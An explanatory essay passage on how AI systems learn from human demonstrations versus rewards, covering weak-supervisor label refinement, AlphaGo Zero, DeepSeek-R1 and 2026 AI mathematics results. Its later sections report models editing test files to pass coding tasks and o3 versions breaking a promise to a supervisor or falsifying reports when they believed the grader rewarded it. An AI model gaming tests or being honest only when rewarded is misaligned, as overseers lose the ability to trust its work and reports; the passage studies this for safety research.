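The chess networks that outplayed their teachers benefited because averaging removed mistakes that differed from player to player. Ye and colleagues note that errors in their setting tend to be systematic, so averaging is less likely to remove them. The larger models also had the advantage of having acquired much of the necessary skill in pretraining, and even a flawed demonstration shows what kind of answer a task requires. But they copied some of the mistakes too, and they did much better after training on correct demonstrations.

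### When comparisons stop helping

A developer would normally collect comparisons next, to correct what the clone had learned badly. Ye and colleagues did this with DPO, using small models as judges. The training improved the clones little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

The main problem was the quality of the comparisons. When the team replaced the small judge with a program that had the right answers, DPO improved even a model trained to imitate flawed demonstrations. The small judge's least confident choices were especially harmful. In one experiment with math problems, using all its comparisons gave 32% accuracy after one round, while using only the most confident 15% gave 36%.

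DPO's constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the clone. With accurate comparisons, a low β worked best because it let the policy move far enough to unlearn the demonstrators' mistakes. When the comparisons were unreliable, a low β also let the policy learn the judge's mistakes. A high β prevented that but kept the policy close to the flawed clone, so only a narrow range of settings gave any improvement.

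### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

The team therefore used the comparisons to correct the training data instead of the model. They call the method iterative label refinement. Each round works as follows:

1. A program splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a separate clone on each.
2. Each clone writes new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen. On prompts from its own half, it might just repeat mistakes that it had memorised.
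3. The judge compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the demonstration. The team replaced at most 15% of the simulated demonstrations per round, choosing the cases where the judge was most confident.
5. The original pretrained model starts again and clones the corrected set.

Suppose that for each of 200 prompts, either the demonstration or the new answer is right, but not both. The new answer is right for 110 of them and the demonstration for 90. A judge who chooses correctly 70% of the time will replace 77 wrong demonstrations with right answers and 27 right ones with wrong answers. The number of correct demonstrations rises from 90 to 140, even though the judge is wrong 30% of the time.

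Starting again from the pretrained model also removes the conflict over β. The new clone can differ greatly from the old one because nothing ties it to the old one's errors. The method beat DPO in all four combinations of models and tasks. On mathematics problems, the gain was larger when a model with 7 billion parameters supervised one with 70 billion than when a model with 2 billion supervised one with 7 billion.

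Replacing demonstrations without comparisons made the models worse in the experiments, although in the example, replacing all 200 without a judge would still leave 20 more correct ones. The team suggests that models may get worse when they train on their own unselected output, as other researchers have found.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people working under time pressure. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions, and others had up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained a random forest as a forest that does not appear on maps, and another correctly chose the model's explanation that it is a machine learning method. Refinement improved the model in both rounds. DPO improved it quickly and then stalled when β was low, and improved it slowly when β was high.

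The comparisons in this study seem to have been fairly reliable, since the results most resembled those of the simulations with flawed demonstrations and an accurate judge. A person who has no time to write a good explanation can often still recognise one. A person who doesn't understand the subject may be unable to do either, and time limits don't reproduce that problem.

The experiments also tested only DPO, not RL with a separate reward model, so they do not show that comparisons from weak supervisors are useless. Comparisons by InstructGPT's labellers improved the model a lot, but the labellers were mostly judging tasks they understood.

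### What professionals are paid to demonstrate

Developers still pay people for examples, and they increasingly hire people with professional skills. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, the spreadsheets banks use to value companies and deals. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, a public report on their training and testing, lists labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data.

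At that rate, a financial model that takes eight hours costs $1,200. InstructGPT's first step used 13,000 prompts, and its contractors wrote demonstrations of a few dozen words each. Demonstrations as long as the financial model for the same number of prompts would cost about $16 million.

Editing can reduce the work of producing demonstrations. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes letting annotators improve the better of two answers. The edited answer then ranks above the one they chose, which ranks above the one they rejected, so one edit provides both a demonstration and comparisons. The participants in the email study also seem to have found editing useful. They often rewrote nearly half of GPT-4's draft, but this was still less work than starting from scratch.

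### Written principles in place of examples

Developers can also write down what they want and have a model apply it. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, works this way. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and the revised answers become demonstrations. A model then uses the principles to choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and those choices are used to train the reward model. Developers can thus get thousands of examples from one sentence, such as "choose the less harmful answer". Shaikh and colleagues object that general principles may not capture one person's finer preferences, such as how they like to sign off an email.

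The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI removed most of the detailed rules about style and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take on more consequential work, they need to use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The same reasoning applies equally to demonstrations.

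Much of the new guidance is about working out what a person wants, which is also the problem that inverse reinforcement learning addresses. For example, a user who asks for help with an angry email may later regret sending it. Under the Spec, the model can raise this possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as their decision.

Writing a principle down does not ensure that a model follows it. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values.

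The Spec also relies on worked examples to explain its principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new examples because several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples give little help when values conflict. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character more.

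## Go and mathematics: results beyond any human example

Go and mathematics have checkable rewards, so a system can improve through practice even when nobody could demonstrate the move or proof it needs.

### From human games to self-play

Go is a board game in which two players compete for territory with black and white stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Early versions of AlphaGo started with behavioural cloning, training on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals (Google DeepMind, 2017). RL then improved the cloned network through games against itself, and a second network learned to predict the winner from a position. During a match, a search program used both networks to look ahead.

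The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), gave it the rules, including the board's symmetries, and a network with random settings. The network gives every move a probability and every position a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a promising line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program favours the moves that the search tried most often.
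2. At the end of each game, the rules determine the winner.
3. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the actual results.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The search can improve on the network because it also explores moves that the network considers unlikely. At each point it picks the move a with the highest score

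Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the move has led to, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant.

Suppose c = 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 60%, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average value of 0.1. Move B got only 5%, and the search has tried it 4 times with an average value of 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.17 and B scores 0.3 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.40, so the search tries B next. If B's average value stays high, the search will use most of its remaining simulations on B, and training will then raise the network's probability for B well above 5%.

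Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, π(a) is the search's probability for a move and p(a) is the network's. The second term is the loss from behavioural cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns by imitation, but it imitates a stronger version of itself, and each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger.

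Self-play also avoids the problem that stopped RL in Montezuma's Revenge, where an untrained player never earns a reward. Every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random, and the opponent always improves at the same pace as the player.

### The same network trained on human games

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. The two programs also differed in design, so Silver and colleagues trained another copy of the new network to predict moves in human games from KGS, an online Go server.

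This clone picked the human player's move in 60.4% of test positions, more than any earlier program. It predicted human moves and the results of professional games more accurately than the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. ChauffeurNet showed the same pattern in driving, where the plain clone was best at predicting the human driver's path but drove worst.

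The team then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games against itself. In a tournament between versions, the programs earned these Elo ratings:

| Program | Started from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
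| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the closest comparison to AlphaGo Zero because the two had the same network design and learning algorithm. Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master learned from human games but also used some hand-designed features, so the match does not show how much the human games alone weakened it.

During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred previously unknown variations. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

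These results depend on conditions that few other tasks meet. AlphaGo Zero was programmed with the exact rules of Go, so it could practice on the real game, whereas a driving simulator can only estimate how other drivers will react.

### Sampling solutions and checking the answers

In mathematics, a program can check an answer without being able to find it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used such checks to train a language model, R1-Zero, to reason, and showed it no worked solutions during reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek team started with a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning.

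For each question, the model writes 16 solutions, with the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked sections. A program rewards solutions with the correct answer, or code that passes a set of tests, and gives a further reward for the right format. It does not judge the reasoning. The algorithm then compares each solution's reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

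Training makes solutions with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and get a reward of 1 each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one solution is correct, its A is +3.87. If none are correct, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

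The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6%.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million sampled solutions. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors. R1-Zero's solutions also became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

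### Why the released model got demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at writing and at answering general questions. For the released model, R1, the DeepSeek team went back to the pretrained model and alternated between training on demonstrations and RL. They started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, some edited from R1-Zero's output. The table shows the results after each stage, in percent.

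| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese school olympiad 2024 | Following instructions | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Thousands of demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Demonstrations of reasoning, writing and other tasks | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| RL on reasoning and general tasks (R1) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

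A few thousand demonstrations, without any RL, raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59% and made the model much better at following instructions. But R1 never matched R1-Zero on the Chinese mathematics olympiad, and it also scored lower on a test of graduate-level science.

DeepSeek had skipped demonstrations in R1-Zero because the team suspected that human reasoning would limit what the model could discover. People's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them, so a model trained to imitate them has no examples of these to copy. The olympiad result is consistent with this, but R1's training also differed in other ways. For example, the team added a reward for reasoning in a single language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy.

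### New ability or better odds

Only the RL stage of R1-Zero's training did without human-written solutions. Its pretraining text contained much mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. According to the DeepSeek team, this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions from which RL could select the good ones. Some web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The model's exposure to solutions before RL raises the question of whether RL creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

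In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. A pretrained model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average score from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

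Yue and colleagues found that, across several families of models, those trained by RL did better than their base models when both had few attempts at a problem, but worse when both had many. This held for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The team concluded that the base model limits what this kind of RL can achieve, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new reasoning patterns.

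Some of the base models' success in mathematics may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of producing the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Luck cannot explain the results in programming, where a random program would almost never pass the tests.

A more serious problem with the conclusion is that the base model may have some chance of producing a solution, but too small a chance to find it in practice. Suppose a proof has 50 important steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the whole proof about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. If RL raises the chance to 90% per step, the model finds the proof about once in 200 attempts, so in practice only the trained model can prove the theorem.

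Later work suggests that whether RL can take a model beyond its base depends on the training problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. RL improved results even with 128 attempts per problem, but only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum that builds from easier problems to harder ones. This is consistent with R1-Zero's training, in which the model learns almost nothing from a problem it almost never solves.

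### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, argued for much wider use of trial and error in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They wrote that learning from human data was approaching its limits in mathematics, programming and science, because developers had used most of the good sources and the data does not contain new theorems and discoveries.

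They also argued that a system that imitates people copies the mistakes of their time. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by making predictions and comparing them with what happened, and an AI system would have to do the same.

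Silver and Sutton proposed basing rewards on measured consequences instead of a person's opinion of an answer. If a user wants to get fitter, for instance, the reward could combine their heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. The user could then say whether they were satisfied, and the system would adjust the combination.

AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. It therefore supports learning from experience, but not doing without demonstrations altogether.

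### Proofs that nobody could have demonstrated

In 2026 AI systems proved many results that no person had proved. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In August, OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems for about $2,000 worth of tokens. Each problem had been open for at least ten years, according to a Forbes report quoted on Slashdot. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as explaining that people used the same model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model then wrote formal versions.

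In early October, OpenAI released 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a formal version for the proof checker Lean was ready the next day.

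On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the preceding few months.

No training data could have contained these proofs, but people had solved related problems. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the work that preceded the proof of local smoothing. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and two proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The model's main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation. The model had probably been trained on the earlier papers, so it may have had demonstrations of useful methods but none of the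 solution.

Researchers can also reward progress on a problem whose answer nobody knows. Epoch AI has published a set of open problems, each with a program that checks whether a solution is correct. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1 and −1. If you multiply any two rows together column by column, the results must add up to zero. People had searched for such a grid without success, but a computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in a proposed grid in moments.

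Developers have published little about how they trained the models behind the proofs of 2026. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's rewards, number of training steps and learning algorithm, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released comparable details for these models. The announcements mostly describe the results and, in some cases, the cost and the number of agents. OpenAI put an earlier model, o3, through a long RL run, so RL probably played a large part in its later models too, but AI companies also pay experts to write worked examples. The proofs show that a model can go beyond human examples, but not how much of that ability came from RL, pretraining or searching longer for each answer.

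### Learning to please the grader

When a score replaces examples, a model can learn to raise the score without doing the intended task. In coding tasks, RL often rewards a model when its program passes tests. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models this way without checking how they passed, both learned to edit the test files.

A model whose goal is a high score and one whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate the two by changing models' beliefs about their grader and measuring whether the models' behaviour changed.

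To change a model's beliefs, the team fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set of documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In another set, the preferences are reversed. The team trained a separate copy on each set and gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

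Both parties had to appear in the documents, because in early tests that described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others wanted the same. The documents also never showed an AI system following a preference, since the model might have just imitated that system.

The team applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in its RL run and without any safety training. They repeated it with three choices of coding style, and with users and a fictional EU law as other parties. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 kinds of task. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to what the documents said about any authority.

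The team then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The difference in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before reading the documents. Believing that the grader valued honesty made it keep its word, which suggests that its honesty depended on the reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

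Højmark and colleagues studied a single RL run and mostly short tasks. The trend was weaker or mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The model versions they studied also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. They warn that this training may be less effective on a model that seeks reward, because the model may learn only what the grader rewards in that situation.

### Imitation as a restraint

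This problem is a reason to keep using demonstrations, because a policy that imitates people is likely to do what people do. Training on a score can instead lead a policy to adopt any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that no developer thought to forbid.

Suppose 2% of programmers would edit the tests when they cannot make their program pass. A model that imitates them faithfully will do the same about 2% of the time. Suppose also that an RL policy can pass 60% of the tests honestly and all of them by editing the test file. If the reward depends only on passing tests, editing earns more, and training will push the policy towards doing it every time.

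Developers can combine the two approaches by penalising a policy for moving away from a reference model, as they did with book summaries and InstructGPT. DeepSeek used only a small penalty for R1-Zero, but replaced the reference with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move any distance from its starting point.

Imitation also copies human faults. The clone in the example still cheats 2% of the time, and human writing contains plenty of lies, prejudice and bad reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the biases in human reasoning as one reason for avoiding demonstrations. Averaging or ranking demonstrations can sometimes remove individual errors, as with the helicopter, but not faults that most demonstrators share.

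Demonstrations can even teach a model to favour its grader. To test their method, Højmark and colleagues needed a model known to do this, so they made one by supervised fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour. Imitation is therefore only as safe as the behaviour it copies, and it offers little protection in situations the demonstrations do not cover.

### What a program can check

How safely a score can replace examples depends on what the score measures. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step, so an invalid proof can earn a reward only if the checker has a flaw. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Checking only the final answer to a school problem is weaker, because faulty reasoning can produce the right number. Tests for a computer program are weaker still, because they cover only some inputs and the model may be able to tamper with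 them.

Even a correct proof may not give people what they want from mathematics. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if and when mathematicians understand the ideas in the 372 papers, they will find new uses for them, some practical. Training can use a checker to reward correct proofs, but the checker cannot measure whether a reader will learn anything from them.

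DeepSeek could not find a reliable rule for scoring writing and general advice, so it used reward models instead. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of RL, because longer training on their scores could teach the model to exploit the reward models. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek also relied on demonstrations prepared by people.

Silver and Sutton's proposal to measure consequences would help with some of these tasks, but measurements can mislead too. An assistant rewarded for a user's daily steps might encourage someone with an injured knee to keep walking. The consequences of a public policy may take decades to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different one. If employment falls after a government raises a tax, the cause may have been the tax or a recession that would have happened anyway, and no program can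 work out the right reward from the employment figures alone.
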